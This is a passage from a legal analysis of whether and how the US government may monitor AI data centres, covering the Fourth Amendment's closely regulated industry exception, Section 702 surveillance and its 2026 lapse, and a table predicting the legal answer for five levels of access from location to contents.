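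A court would first ask whether AI data centres are a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. Hotels need licences and must follow many rules, but the Court refused to add them because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

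Most data centres are more like hotels than mines in this respect. They host websites and payroll systems, and few laws single them out for close supervision. The best argument for treating some of them as closely regulated comes from *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 mining case in which the Court observed that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could qualify without a long history of regulation. A detailed licensing law for clusters that train frontier models might therefore create a closely regulated industry, though the argument would weaken as the law covered more ordinary data centres.

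The exception would not give inspectors access to everything in the building. Unlike a junkyard owner, a hospital that stores patient records in the same data centre as an AI developer has not chosen a trade in which people expect inspections. Inspectors might be able to count the chips without a warrant but still need one to open the hospital's files.

In *Patel*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. It objected that owners could be arrested for refusing before they had any chance to challenge the demand, but it accepted that hotels could be required to keep a register, which is much like a cloud company's customer list. A subpoena that the company can contest before a neutral decision-maker would solve the problem the Court identified. In 1974, the Court also rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a law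 that made them report large cash transactions, which is similar to reporting runs above a compute threshold. So the government could probably get information at the first three levels without any special rule for the industry.

### Foreign customers and Section 702

The Fourth Amendment gives foreigners abroad little or no protection, and the government can target them under Section 702 without individual warrants. Section 702 requires "electronic communication service providers" to help, and Congress widened the definition of that term in 2024. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had not let the Justice Department widen it on its own, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2024). EFF, a digital rights group, cites a New York Times report that the unnamed company in that case was a data centre.

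The new definition covers service providers with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. An explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2024) called this a "technical modification". Critics feared that it could reach coffee shops and landlords, although the final text exempts restaurants, hotels and homes. According to CyberScoop, the change was reportedly aimed at data centres, though the target has not been formally disclosed. An AI data centre that stores chats or customers' files easily fits the definition, but it is less clear whether a cluster used only for training does.

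Even where the definition covers a data centre, the government has no general power to monitor computing there. Every target must be a foreigner abroad, and Mondaq lists the permitted subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. The government might be able to collect a foreign weapons laboratory's conversations with an American chatbot, but it could not demand a list of every large training run or target an American developer.

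Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218 (International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*). Collection continues because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the existing orders run until 17 March 2027. The community site anoni.net reported in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) that Congress had not decided by mid-November whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. A separate Senate bill would repeal the wider definition, so the provision on data centres might be repealed even if Section 702 is renewed.

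### The likely answer at each level

The middle column is a prediction, and most of it concerns monitoring inside the United States.

| Level of access | Likely legal answer | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | The government can require owners to report where large clusters are | Whether constant tracking of a chip counts as a search |
| 2. Customer | It can require cloud companies to keep customer records and produce them, if they can challenge the demand first | Whether *Chatrie* protects an individual's record of renting chips |
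| 3. Volume | It can require reports of total compute, which would probably pass the *Zauderer* test | Whether years of detailed usage logs reveal enough to need a warrant |
| 4. Type of work | It can probably ask a developer to declare training runs, but a duty on cloud companies to classify everyone's work is doubtful | Whether classifying work from power or traffic is a search, and whether judging its danger is a fact or an opinion |
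| 5. Contents | It generally needs a warrant or valid consent, except for targeted foreigners abroad | Whether encryption adds protection in the cloud, whether a compelled back door is speech, and whether frontier AI could be a closely regulated industry |
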